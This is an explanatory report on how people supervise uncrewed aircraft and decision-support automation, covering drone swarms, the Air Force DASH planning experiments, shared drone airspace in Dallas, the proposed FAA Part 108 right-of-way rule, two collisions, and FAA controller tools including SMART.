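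One of the two industry groups behind the project demonstrated eight drones in Wales on 28 April. The aim was for one operator to supervise many drones, but Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reported that each drone had its own human pilot that day as a safety requirement. The company said real operations would not require this. Safety pilots are a sensible precaution, and a record of how often they took over would be valuable. If each drone needed one intervention an hour, a lone operator with 100 drones would have to intervene every 36 seconds on average.

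Dstl's announcement says the Army could judge how well the systems carried out battlefield tasks, but it gives no workload figures. Eight drones are also within the limit of ten in the first example above, so flying them successfully would not by itself show that group commands overcome that limit.

In other trials, the person in charge was in the air. Ergöçün (2026) reported on flights in Türkiye under the K-SWARM programme, run by the Italian company Leonardo and the Turkish company Baykar. An uncrewed Kizilelma jet autonomously taxied, took off and joined a crewed M-346. The M-346's pilots then told it to change formation, move to a new position, break away and rejoin. The companies say it carried out every manoeuvre accurately.

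The pilots commanded a single uncrewed jet by play, meaning that they chose a formation and the software flew the jet into it. The companies hope this will reduce pilots' workload, but the flights do not show that it does. Directing even one more aircraft adds work unless that aircraft takes over something the pilots would otherwise do. A fair test would compare pilots' workload over the whole mission with and without the uncrewed jet.

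The US Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters. Singsit (2026) reported in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* that one model, the YFQ-44A, had flown under tactical control from an F-22 fighter. Stassis (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* that another model, the YFQ-42A, had fired a missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. These tests show what the aircraft can do, but no one appears to have published measurements of the workload they place on pilots.

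The programme has, however, published the cause of an accident. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off, injuring nobody. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot was a new design for this aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. The manufacturer changed the software, and the model was flying again by 21 May.

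The fault was in basic flight control, not in how the aircraft worked with people, but it still matters for supervision. A person directing several aircraft would have little chance of correcting such a fault seconds after take-off. Aircraft that share software may also share its faults, so one bad calculation could affect every aircraft in a group at once. The simple formula does not cover this case because it assumes that vehicles need help one at a time.

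### Machine planners beside battle managers

Machines can also help people decide what to do before anyone gives a command. In 2025, the US Air Force tested this in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants included battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons. Six company teams and one Air Force team built the software.

The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in the summer, and the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. The third, DASH-3, took place in September with American, Canadian and British participants, who had to produce whole courses of action. A problem might be to plan an airstrike, find new bases for aircraft after an attack on their airfield, or protect a drifting ship.

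| Experiment and measure | Machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| DASH-2, time to produce options | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes |
| DASH-2, number of options | 10 | 3 |
| DASH-3, time to produce options | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| DASH-3, share of options that were valid | 97% (best system) | 48% |

The DASH-2 figures in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the experiments, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. By his figures, machines generated about three times as many options as people did, but the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, says 30 times as many. The two figures may describe different tools or come from different ways of counting.

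In both accounts the machines were much faster than people, but the accounts differ in tone about quality. Henley describes the software as about as accurate as people. General Claude said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, which can prevent such a weapon from finding its target. He attributed some of the problems to the software having been developed in only two weeks, and expected later versions to account for such details.

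The weapon and the target in the cloud error both exist, and the weapon might work well on another day, so the error differs from the invented facts that people often fear from language models. To notice the error, a reviewer has to think of something missing from the plan.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, said in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that his team had observed no such inventions in DASH-3. But the simulation did not fully include weather, so staff added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent result is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed the kind of error General Claude described.

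### Was the comparison fair?

This comparison sets the best system's 97 per cent against 48 per cent for humans in general. Picking the top scorer after a test overstates how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced 30 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being valid, the best score would average about 89 per cent, with the extra 9 points due only to luck.

The gap of 49 percentage points is unlikely to be due to luck unless the number of plans was very small, but the winning tool would probably score somewhat lower on new problems. The accounts of DASH-3 do not give the scores of the other tools or of the best human team, so readers cannot compare a typical tool with typical people, or the best tool with the best people.

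The human planners also worked under difficult conditions. In *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to solve the problems. The organisers deliberately put them under pressure, and they often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

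The software received the same briefing, but the winning tool's developers had already put all the briefing's data into a consistent form and translated the written parts for the tool. The time of under a minute excludes that work. In a real operation, the information would keep changing, and somebody would have to keep preparing it.

The result is still useful, because wars also present people with unfamiliar problems and little time, and a commander would naturally choose the best tool available. DASH-3 is good evidence that a well-prepared machine can outperform people who have to absorb a lot of new information quickly. It is much weaker evidence about experienced staff doing familiar work, which is closer to a controller's job in a sector he or she knows well.

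A fairer test would select the best tool on one set of problems and then try it on another, against crews trained for that kind of work. It would also measure how well crews perform with the tool, since the Air Force intends people to make the final decision. According to Breaking Defense, none of the tools was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that people can carry out.

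### Who checks thousands of options?

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. At 30 seconds per solution, a person would need 50 hours to check one tool's output. In practice, software has to rank the solutions and choose which ones people see, so it makes much of the decision.

Ranking can push mistakes to the top of the list. If infrared weapons are cheaper and quicker to use than the alternatives, a program that doesn't account for cloud will rank them first on a cloudy day, because it includes their advantages but not their main weakness. Even if only a few of the 300 options are invalid, they may be the ones the commander sees. A long list also gives little protection if every option relies on the same mistaken assumption.

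People can still improve a short list by checking it. Suppose 97 of 100 plans are valid, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the bad ones but also wrongly rejects 20 per cent of the good ones. The reviewer accepts about 78 plans, of which more than 99 per cent are valid. Losing about 19 good plans matters little when there are plenty of others, so having more options can reduce the downside of cautious checking, provided the reviewer has time and can recognise the mistakes.

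It is uncertain whether reviewers can catch bad machine plans. In DASH-3, about half the plans people produced were invalid. Checking a plan may be easier than writing one, but people who do not know how a weapon works will struggle to spot its misuse. The experiment's figures for machine plans do not show how many bad ones the participants would have caught.

Participants' growing trust does not settle the question either. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an American participant in DASH-3, was sceptical at first but came to see the tools as a good starting point, and described some of their plans as about "80% solutions". Using the plans as drafts is reasonable if the user knows which parts need work. Distrust can also be misplaced. The War Zone describes an earlier DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in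 danger.

The DASH tasks resemble traffic flow management more than separation, because people have minutes or hours to compare plans. Comparing several options, as the pilots' associations want crews to do, takes time. If a controller had ten ways to separate the two head-on airliners and spent 10 seconds reading each, the aircraft would be 25 nautical miles closer by the end. For decisions this urgent, the software would have to offer very few options, each already checked against fixed limits, ideally by a separate program with its own data source.

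## Drones and piloted aircraft in the same airspace

Unlike the Fort Campbell swarm, which flew over a military training site, delivery drones fly over American suburbs. There they share the lowest few hundred feet of sky with ambulance helicopters, crop-sprayers and gliders, usually with no controller keeping them apart. Drone operators rely mainly on software that compares flight plans before take-off. This works for drones whose operators take part but does little to protect everyone else, and drone companies and pilots disagree about who should provide that protection.

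### How drones share the sky

Strategic deconfliction means removing conflicts between planned flights before take-off. In the United States, it is the core of uncrewed aircraft system traffic management (UTM). The FAA sets the rules, and private companies run the service.

A drone operator's software describes the planned flight as a chain of blocks of airspace, each with side boundaries, a lowest and highest height, and a start and end time. It shares these blocks with the other operators' software, which checks them for overlaps in both space and time. If two plans of equal priority overlap, the operator who filed later has to change the route, height or timing. The drone takes off only when its plan is clear of the others, and the software monitors whether it stays inside its blocks.

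For example, one drone operator might reserve the air above a road junction, between 150 and 200 feet, from 12:03:00 to 12:04:00. A second operator might then file a plan to use the same block from 12:03:40 to 12:04:40, so the plans overlap for 20 seconds. The second drone can leave 20 seconds later, cross the junction at 250 feet or go around it.

As long as every drone stays in its blocks, the plans ensure separation, as NATS requires of its trainees. But drones leave late and meet headwinds, so each block has to stay reserved for longer than the crossing takes. If operators extend each reservation from one minute to three to allow for delays, the number of drones that can pass through the block above the junction falls from 60 an hour to 20.

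### The record in Dallas

The largest American test of this system is around Dallas. CANSO's *Scaling up drone operations* describes how the FAA asked drone companies for ways to reduce the risk of collisions between drones. Several companies that flew or planned to fly in Dallas then built a shared framework. It began with four service providers and has grown to about 15 companies, which together offer around 5,000 flights a day.

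Two of them, Wing and the food delivery company Flytrex, fly over the same suburbs. Flytrex said in an announcement published by sUAS News, *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), that its overlapping flights with other operators had reached nearly 10,000 a month by June. Its detailed figures cover January and February, when Flytrex and Wing made about 8,000 flights in shared airspace over Little Elm and Wylie and flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. Flytrex reports that the software resolved every overlap between plans and that there were no airspace conflicts.

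These are the company's own figures, and "overlapping" means that the flights used shared airspace, not that their plans conflicted. Flytrex does not say how many plans the software had to change, so readers cannot tell whether it resolved thousands of conflicts or a few dozen. If the software rejects every plan that conflicts with another, a record of no conflicts between approved plans shows only that it followed its rules. Flytrex also does not report how many drones left their blocks in flight.

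Even if "no conflicts" means that no two drones came too close in flight, 8,000 flights is a small sample. A system that caused one conflict in every 2,700 flights would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 8,000 flights without any. At that rate, 5,000 flights a day would produce nearly two conflicts.

As traffic grows, the software will also have to handle a faster-growing number of possible conflicts. Each flight can conflict with any other in the area at the time, so possible conflicts increase roughly with the square of the number of flights. Flytrex says that daily flights in February were 3.15 times the January level, which would have raised the number of possible conflicts about tenfold.

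### What the shared plans leave out

A drone's flight plan can fail after take-off. The drone may have to wait for a customer's dog to leave the garden, or turn back with a weak battery. Monitoring software can detect that it has left its blocks of airspace and alert other operators, but a person or an automated system must then move the other drones.

Emergency drones raise a similar problem, because a police drone on its way to a crash has good reason to fly through blocks of airspace that a delivery company has reserved. According to HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America's Public Safety Drone Programs*, testing of which flights should have priority has been limited.

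The larger problem is aircraft that never file a plan with the service. American drone operators can get automatic permission to fly near many airports, but as AVBrief puts it, "authorization is not separation". Permission does not keep a drone clear of a crop-sprayer turning back into a field or a helicopter landing at an accident.

The pilots of those aircraft often have no way to detect the drone. In Ryan's *CAA Warns of Emergency Flight Disruptions by Drones*, a British air ambulance pilot explains that his helicopter has no sensors for finding them. British regulators counted nine air ambulance flights affected by drones in 2025, or roughly 1 in 5,400, based on the approximately 134 missions the ambulance charities fly each day. The true number could be higher, because crews can only report drones they notice. In the United States, 20 per cent of crop-spraying operators reported at least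 one unsafe encounter in the 2025 season.

Controllers may not see the drones either. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Conspicuity White Paper* (2025) notes that current methods of keeping aircraft apart were designed for larger aircraft that show up well on radar and have pilots on board. The Dallas framework doesn't depend on exchanging data with air traffic control, which makes it easier to start a service. The lack of shared data matters little while drones stay below 400 feet and away from airports, but a controller who clears a helicopter to descend to a hospital roof would not know which drones had reserved the airspace nearby.

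European regulators chose to involve controllers from the start. Under the European U-space system, authorities designate airspace in which drones must use certified traffic services. Where a designated area lies inside controlled airspace, the controller can temporarily close part of it to drones so that a piloted aircraft can pass, then reopen it. This keeps drones and piloted aircraft apart even if the pilot never sees a drone, but it gives the controller another task. If 20 helicopters an hour each needed a change that took 45 seconds, the controller would spend a quarter of the hour closing and reopening airspace.

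Researchers could measure that workload in simulation, but they would need to include the time controllers spend checking that the drones have left. They cannot yet measure it in daily operations. CANSO reports that trials have succeeded, but that EASA certified the first U-space service provider only in 2025 and Europe still has no designated U-space.

### Planning before flight or adjusting during it

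Companies disagree about how well planning can keep aircraft apart. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported in October 2026 that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson differ over strategic deconfliction, which separates flight paths before takeoff, and "dynamic" deconfliction, in which aircraft adjust their paths in flight.

The two companies' aircraft do very different work. A delivery drone flies a short trip that software can plan to the second. An ambulance helicopter's crew may learn their destination minutes before take-off, and a crop-sprayer's pilot decides when to turn by looking at the field. These pilots could file flight plans, but they would have to either reserve far more airspace than they needed or keep changing the plan.

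Mehrnaz Sabet, who leads a NASA-funded team at Cornell University, compares drone traffic to driving. Drivers know their route but don't clear it with every other driver before leaving home. They follow shared rules and adjust as they go. In NASA's account of the project, Sabet calls this kind of adjustment between drones the "missing piece". The team could not fly 100 drones at once, so it built a virtual city to test ways of keeping them apart, then began checking the results with real aircraft.

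The comparison with roads is limited because cars travel in lanes and can stop, while drones converge from any direction and use up their batteries if they hover to let others pass. A drone that moves aside may also enter a block that another has reserved, so one adjustment can lead to several more. Planning avoids this and still works if the drones lose contact with one another.

The FAA's model includes both methods. Commercial UAV News describes one layer for planning before flight and another for changes during flight, which should be few compared with the total traffic. Some companies are combining the two in one product. One of them, the Danish company Skypuzzler, uses mathematical algorithms instead of AI models, according to Magill (2026) in *As Drone Traffic Grows, Skypuzzler Makes the Case Against AI*.

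The dispute is therefore mostly about how often plans fail. With 5,000 flights a day, if 1 in 1,000 drones left its blocks, people could deal with each of the 5 cases. If 1 in 20 did, software would have to handle most of the 250 cases. The Dallas operators' monitoring software should already have the figures to settle this, and publishing them would be more useful than publishing another count of flights.

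Neither method helps when a helicopter doesn't share its plan or position. Either the drone must then detect the helicopter or the helicopter's pilot must spot the drone.

### Who gives way?

American drones must currently give way to all other aircraft, and their operators need special permission to fly them out of sight. A proposed FAA rule, Part 108, would make such flights routine and change which aircraft have priority.

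The change depends on ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast), equipment that transmits an aircraft's satellite position and speed at least once a second. Most aircraft in busy controlled airspace must carry it, but many that fly only at low level don't have to. Under the proposal, a drone would have to give way to a piloted aircraft that broadcasts its position through ADS-B or an approved substitute. A piloted aircraft that doesn't broadcast would usually have to give way to the drone. Ray (2026) reports in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* that all piloted aircraft would keep priority in the controlled airspace around busier airports, during take-off and landing at any airport or heliport, and over the most densely populated areas.

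The FAA received about 3,100 comments in the first round (AVweb, *FAA Declines Extension for Part 108 Comment Period*), and more than half concerned right of way (AVweb, *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*). Many commenters objected that rules that vary by area would confuse pilots, and others questioned whether piloted aircraft can yield to drones.

The second objection is more serious. A helicopter at 100 knots and a drone flying towards it at 20 knots close at 2 nautical miles a minute. If the pilot first sees the drone a quarter of a mile away, the pilot has 7.5 seconds to avoid it. If the drone's equipment detects the helicopter's broadcast at 3 miles, the drone has 90 seconds to move out of the way. It makes most sense to give the duty to yield to whichever aircraft can detect the other first.

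The FAA recognised this difficulty when an advisory committee recommended a similar rule in 2022. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, records the FAA's view that aircraft without ADS-B, and police or military aircraft flying with it switched off, would have trouble giving way.

Drone companies reasonably reply that a drone with only an ADS-B receiver cannot yield to an aircraft that doesn't broadcast, even if the rules require it to. The old rule therefore gives the pilot priority over a drone that may not detect the aircraft. Changing the rule would not itself help either detect the other, but it would give pilots a reason to start broadcasting, which would let every drone with a receiver detect them.

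The argument is largely about who should carry the extra equipment. The FAA wants a cheap portable transmitter that works even in a glider with no electrical system. GAO reports that prototypes exist, but that their signal weakens depending on where the pilot mounts the device, which way it points and how the aircraft is built. Some pilots also fear that authorities would use the broadcasts to track them. General aviation groups would rather drones carry a second sensor that can detect aircraft that don't broadcast.

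The rule was not final as of early December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that White House reviewers had held the text since 10 July and that the legal deadline was 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reported that a Transportation Department official said in July that the final rule would be very close to what the public had already seen. If so, it will probably keep the change in priority in some form.

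### Detect and avoid

Detect-and-avoid equipment lets an uncrewed aircraft sense other traffic and keep clear of it. GAO compared the main options for small drones.

| Equipment | What it can find | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast their position | Misses all others; hills can block the signal |
| Cameras | Aircraft in view | Cloud and darkness; may confuse aircraft with birds |
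| Microphones | Aircraft with audible engines or propellers | Wind and road noise |
| Ground radar | Aircraft near the radar, by day or night | Short range; hard to move |

By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 requests to fly drones out of sight, most of which relied on ADS-B receivers. A second sensor would find more aircraft and provide a backup if someone jammed the satellite signal. It would also make the drone heavier and so more dangerous in a collision. The sensor is worth adding only if it prevents enough collisions to make up for the extra harm in those that still happen, and nobody seems to have published an estimate of either effect.

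Piloted aircraft cannot use the same method to find drones. The FAA generally forbids small drones to transmit ADS-B, because hundreds of thousands of them could crowd the frequency that airliners use. Drones send out an identification signal for the police, but its range varies too much between models for pilots to rely on it.

Larger uncrewed aircraft, such as cargo planes with a pilot on the ground, also have to share the airspace around airports with other traffic. In April 2026, AVweb reported that the American company Reliable Robotics had finished a series of detect-and-avoid flights for the FAA at Hollister Municipal Airport in California. Its system uses ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, and shows alerts and suggested manoeuvres to a remote pilot.

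Airports are difficult because aircraft there routinely fly close together and towards each other. One aircraft may be flying parallel to the runway before turning to land, while another a mile to its side is on final approach in the opposite direction. At 90 knots each, they close at 3 nautical miles a minute. A system with settings meant for cruising flight might prompt one of them to manoeuvre, although both are flying as local pilots expect. If the settings are too relaxed, the system will miss an aircraft that is in the way.

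The Hollister flights tested how ACAS X changes its behaviour at the boundary between these two kinds of airspace. The company says the results helped confirm that behaviour, and has given the data to the committees that write the technical standards. It has not published how often the system gave false or late alerts. The other aircraft also flew scripted paths. This is a sensible way to test equipment, but a busy weekend at a small airport would include student pilots who turn early and aircraft without transponders.

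*Why can't large drones just fly with regular air traffic?*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that a remote pilot's commands travel over a radio link and that there must be procedures for losing it. If the link fails while another aircraft is approaching, guidance on the pilot's screen is useless. The drone then has to avoid the other aircraft by itself or follow a path that others can predict.

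### One operator, many aircraft

Remote flying becomes much cheaper if one person can look after several aircraft. A NASA-sponsored working group, Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations, is studying how to do this safely in ordinary airspace. It was formerly called the m:N group, for *m* operators and *N* aircraft. Aptima (2026), the company that runs the group, says research presented to it found that communication demands, more than the number of aircraft, were the main influence on operators' workload and performance.

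This fits the experience of the Fort Campbell commanders, whose workload depended only loosely on the size of the swarm. It also means that a safe number of aircraft in one place may be unsafe in another. An operator with 12 aircraft in quiet airspace might handle two 20-second radio exchanges an hour for each, and so talk for 8 minutes of the hour. With only 5 aircraft near a busy airport and 12 exchanges an hour for each, the operator would talk for 20 minutes. A rule that only capped the number of aircraft per person would restrict the first job before the second, even though the second requires more talking.

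Aptima limits the finding to the operations the researchers studied. Package drones that need no radio calls may well be different. One of the group's teams is now modelling when people need to step in, so that a company could simulate its operation thousands of times before asking the FAA to approve it. The simulations will need realistic rates of faults and interventions, which is another reason to collect those rates from drones already in service.

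Responsibility also limits how much work automation can save. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues describe mismatches in which a machine has the authority to act but a person remains responsible for the result. The person then has the extra work of monitoring the machine. If software steers 20 drones around other traffic and one operator is responsible for every turn, checking the turns could take up the time the software saved.

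Neogi and colleagues expect that new kinds of aircraft will need people to handle unforeseen problems for some time. They cite a review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible disaster. Equipment had failed in 55 per cent of these, and more than 45 per cent of those failures had no checklist or procedure, which amounts to about a quarter of all the incidents. The review covers only successes, so it doesn't show how often pilots fail in such cases. The pilots were also aboard the aircraft they saved, whereas a remote operator would have to notice the problem on a screen showing many aircraft.

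### Crowded military airspace

Military commanders have less control over who is in the sky. At a US Army aviation meeting in February 2026, most of the panels that discussed drones raised airspace management as a problem, according to DVIDS's *Expanded Maneuver* (2026), an Army news report. One trainer pointed out that even if units can coordinate with friendly drones, they must still avoid enemy drones, whose operators don't share their plans.

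The Army mostly relies on rules agreed in advance, because an enemy may jam its communications. DVIDS's *3rd Combat Aviation Brigade Innovates Airspace Management for Congested Battlespace* describes a three-colour scheme. Green means that no helicopters are due, and small drones may fly up to 500 feet. Under amber, the drones must stay to the side of the corridors that helicopters will use. Red grounds all the drones and is only for emergencies or sudden changes of mission.

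Soldiers with little flying experience can easily remember this scheme, and green and amber can follow a timetable that needs no radio. Red is the weak point because it covers unscheduled cases. The order has to reach every drone operator quickly, perhaps while the enemy is jamming the radios. The unit planned to test the scheme in a large exercise in April 2026.

DARPA's ASTARTE programme takes the opposite approach. Its software is meant to build a current picture of the airspace above an Army division and plan routes that keep aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery fire out of one another's way, changing them as the battle changes. This could open airspace that fixed rules would leave empty. But a new plan helps only those who receive it, so the gain depends on communications that the Army, in its rules, assumes may fail. DARPA does not seem to have published test results detailed enough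 to compare the two approaches. A useful test would measure how many of the software's routes conflicted, how long replanning took, and how both changed as links dropped out.

### A drone and a transport aircraft over Afghanistan

On 15 August 2011, a US Air Force C-130 transport was descending to a base at Sharana, in eastern Afghanistan, when it hit an Army RQ-7B Shadow, a 375-pound surveillance drone. The Washington Post's *War zones* reconstructed the accident from military safety files. The drone tore open the left wing between two propellers, and fuel poured out. The crew shut down an engine and landed within two minutes, and nobody was hurt. About 50 seconds later, the drone's operator radioed the tower to say he had lost track of his aircraft. The controller replied that a C-130 had just hit a drone, probably his.

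The military censored the official cause before releasing the safety files. Army officials quoted by sUAS News (2011) said soon after the collision that the Shadow had been circling where air traffic control had sent it, and that the C-130 had not followed its procedure. *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (sUAS News, 2013) later printed what it presented as the investigators' finding, that the collision resulted from the C-130's departure from procedure and from the management of the airspace, including oversight and the controller's experience. The safety files are consistent with this, since they show that the controller, a civilian contractor, was temporarily demoted and retrained.

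The printed finding may have the drone's altitude wrong. It says the drone was 4,500 feet above the ground, but the Army officials had described it as circling 4,500 feet from the end of the runway. The Washington Post puts the collision about a quarter of a mile up, or about 1,300 feet. To land within two minutes from 4,500 feet, the damaged C-130 would have had to descend at more than 2,000 feet a minute. From 1,300 feet, it would have needed about 650 feet a minute, a much more normal rate for an approach. The finding is therefore more reliable about blame, where it agrees with other accounts, than about the details.

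On this evidence, the plan gave the two aircraft separate places, but the C-130 left its own. Communication then failed, because the controller either did not notice or did not warn the crews in time. Detection failed last, since most military drones of the period had no equipment for avoiding other aircraft. The drone's operator learned of the collision from the controller. Better planning software would have made little difference, because it would have approved both flights. Monitoring that compared the C-130's actual path with the planned one might have helped if the alert had reached someone with time to act.

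### A balloon at 36,000 feet

Uncrewed aircraft can also fly as high as airliners. On 16 October 2025, a United Airlines Boeing 737 with 112 people on board was cruising over Utah when an object struck its windshield. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the captain had just noticed something on the horizon, and it hit before he could mention it. Flying glass cut his arm. The crew diverted to Salt Lake City and landed safely.

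The company WindBorne then told investigators that it had lost contact with one of its weather balloons nearby. It had launched the balloon from Spokane, Washington, the morning before the collision. An official notice had warned pilots about the launch, but it expired at 5 p.m. that day, almost 14 hours before the collision at 6:43 a.m. The collision happened two states away from the launch site, with the airliner at 36,002 feet and the balloon drifting between 35,800 and 36,200 feet.

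The pilots had little chance of avoiding the balloon by eye. The airliner was flying south-west at 395 knots, and a 73-knot wind was carrying the balloon almost directly towards it. They were closing at about 468 knots, or two-thirds of a nautical mile every 5 seconds. TCAS could have helped only if the balloon had carried a transponder, and the NTSB mentions none in its description of the equipment.

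WindBorne, however, knew roughly where the balloon was, because the balloon had been reporting its position. The last report came from about 8 nautical miles short of the estimated point of collision, the distance the wind would have carried the balloon in seven minutes. That is more than the minimum sideways separation, so a controller who saw only the last position could have turned the airliner away from the wrong place. But a display that moved the balloon forward with the wind could have shown the danger early enough for a small turn.

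Planning and communication both fell short. The notice covered the launch but not the long drift that followed, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the balloon's later positions reached the airliner's crew or their controller. The preliminary report does not give a probable cause, so investigators may still weigh these failures differently.

The last protection was the design of the balloon and the windshield. WindBorne had built the balloon without large metal or rigid parts, and the windshield had to withstand the impact of a four-pound bird and hold cabin pressure with one pane broken. The cabin stayed pressurised, but the glass injured the captain. WindBorne has since strengthened its safeguards, according to *Investigators Trace 737 Windshield Impact to Lost Weather Balloon* (Ewing, 2025). The most useful change would be to send controllers each balloon's current and predicted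 position throughout its flight.

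## How controllers and pilots are brought into design, testing and approval

Many of the weaknesses described so far came to light only when controllers or pilots used a system. NASA's researchers learned in simulation that emergency turns left aircraft without a route, and crews' confusion about whether to obey TCAS became clear only after a collision. IFATCA and the advocates of team design think engineers would avoid such problems if they involved users from the start. The history of American tools supports the weaker claim that users can expose a problem early, but that somebody still has to decide what to do about it and engineers have to be able to build the remedy.

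### Three American tools from the 1990s

The FAA introduced the Advanced Automation System in 1983 to replace the computers and workstations in its towers, terminal facilities and en route centres. It also planned to merge more than 230 facilities into 23. When IBM won the main contract in 1988, the FAA expected the system to cost $4.3 billion and to be complete in 1998. By April 1994 the official estimate was $5.9 billion, and an FAA task force thought $6.9 billion more likely. Aviation Week's *FAA Says It Has Solved ATC Cost Overrun Problem* reports that the FAA cancelled an over-budget modernisation programme in 1994, which appears to be this one.

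GAO's *Air Traffic Control*, a 1992 review by Congress's auditors, credits the FAA with building a demonstration facility to hear controllers' and technicians' concerns early. Two years later, the FAA had still not settled some basic questions, including the format of electronic flight strips, the digital version of the paper slips on which controllers track each flight. Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, told Congress that this indecision was one of three main causes of the program's problems, along with an overambitious plan and weak oversight of IBM.

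The software would have been difficult to build even with settled requirements. It had to carry out hundreds of functions within seconds and recover from failures without losing data. In the component meant for en route centres, programmers had to add, change or delete about as much code as the whole program contained. Nearly 2,100 problems were open in March 1994. IBM rated about 800 as urgent or high-priority, while the FAA's manager thought only 400 needed fixing before formal tests.

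The User Request Evaluation Tool (URET) was a much smaller project. It predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead, helps controllers judge whether they can grant a pilot's request for a different route, and replaces paper flight strips with electronic ones. *Free Flight Phase 1 Technologies* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, December 2001) put its cost at $296.7 million, about a twentieth of the estimate for the Advanced Automation System. URET was over budget too, but prototypes were already helping airlines fly shorter routes, and controllers went on to adopt it.

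The passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) advised controllers on runway assignments and landing order for arriving aircraft. NASA and the FAA tried it in an operational evaluation, and the NASA report *Human Factors Assessment* examined that trial from the controllers' side. The aviation news outlet AIN reported in *Free flight's fast slows down* that the tool increased the number of landings in normal weather. But controllers complained that it could not automatically handle major changes to arrival routes during thunderstorms. By late 2001 the FAA had stopped work on the tool because of what the Inspector General called "serious technical problems".

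| Tool | How users met it | Other difficulties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Automation System | A demonstration facility | Huge scope, weak oversight, unsettled requirements | Cancelled |
| URET | Prototypes in service before the full version | Over budget | Adopted |
| pFAST | An operational evaluation | Could not handle storm reroutes; serious technical problems | Withdrawn |

Users had some part in all three projects, so their involvement alone cannot explain why only URET succeeded. The form of involvement may matter, because a controller who uses a prototype on real traffic every day will find more faults than one who visits a demonstration. But the tools also differed in difficulty. A controller can ignore a conflict probe when it is wrong and still benefit from its electronic strips. A tool that sequences arrivals has to keep working when storms close the usual routes, which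 is also when controllers most need help.

The Inspector General found that the most successful parts of the FAA's programme were systems that let the FAA and airlines share schedules and weather information. The more complex controller tools took about 80 per cent of the money but brought only modest gains in capacity at some locations. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) had classed the approach spacing tool as a higher level of automation than electronic flight strips, because it helps controllers make decisions rather than only presenting data.

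Involving users still mattered in two of the failures. The controllers who used pFAST found its weakness, but engineers did not fix it in time to save the tool. With the Advanced Automation System, the FAA asked for users' views and then took too long to choose between designs. Consulting users without a deadline can make such a project worse, because each new request means rewriting software.

The FAA did not solve the problem in the following decade. In a 2015 audit, *FAA Has Not Effectively Deployed Controller Automation Tools*, the Inspector General concluded that a later tool for managing traffic flow did not adequately meet controllers' needs.

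### What SMART does, and who reviews it

The FAA's newest tool, SMART, has revived the question of how much say users should have. The Air Current reported that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, led the project personally and that three companies competed for it. In June 2026 the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the contract also covers a replacement for the FAA's existing traffic flow software, within which SMART operates.

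The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes SMART as a planning layer alongside existing systems. SMART plans traffic flow and does not separate aircraft. It combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, airline schedules and the number of controllers on duty, to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends different routes or departure times. FedScoop reported at the launch that SMART's purpose is to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety.

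A recommendation passes several people before an aircraft changes its route:

1. FAA specialists in Washington review it at a centre staffed around the clock.
2. The FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, receives it and can forward it to the facilities concerned.
3. Each local facility accepts or rejects it.
4. The airline accepts or rejects the new route.

AVweb reports that local managers decide at the third stage, while The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) reports that controllers do. The difference matters because the FAA needs to train whoever decides. Airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, do the work at the fourth stage. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for a dispatchers' union, told the newspaper that SMART's effect "remains to be seen".

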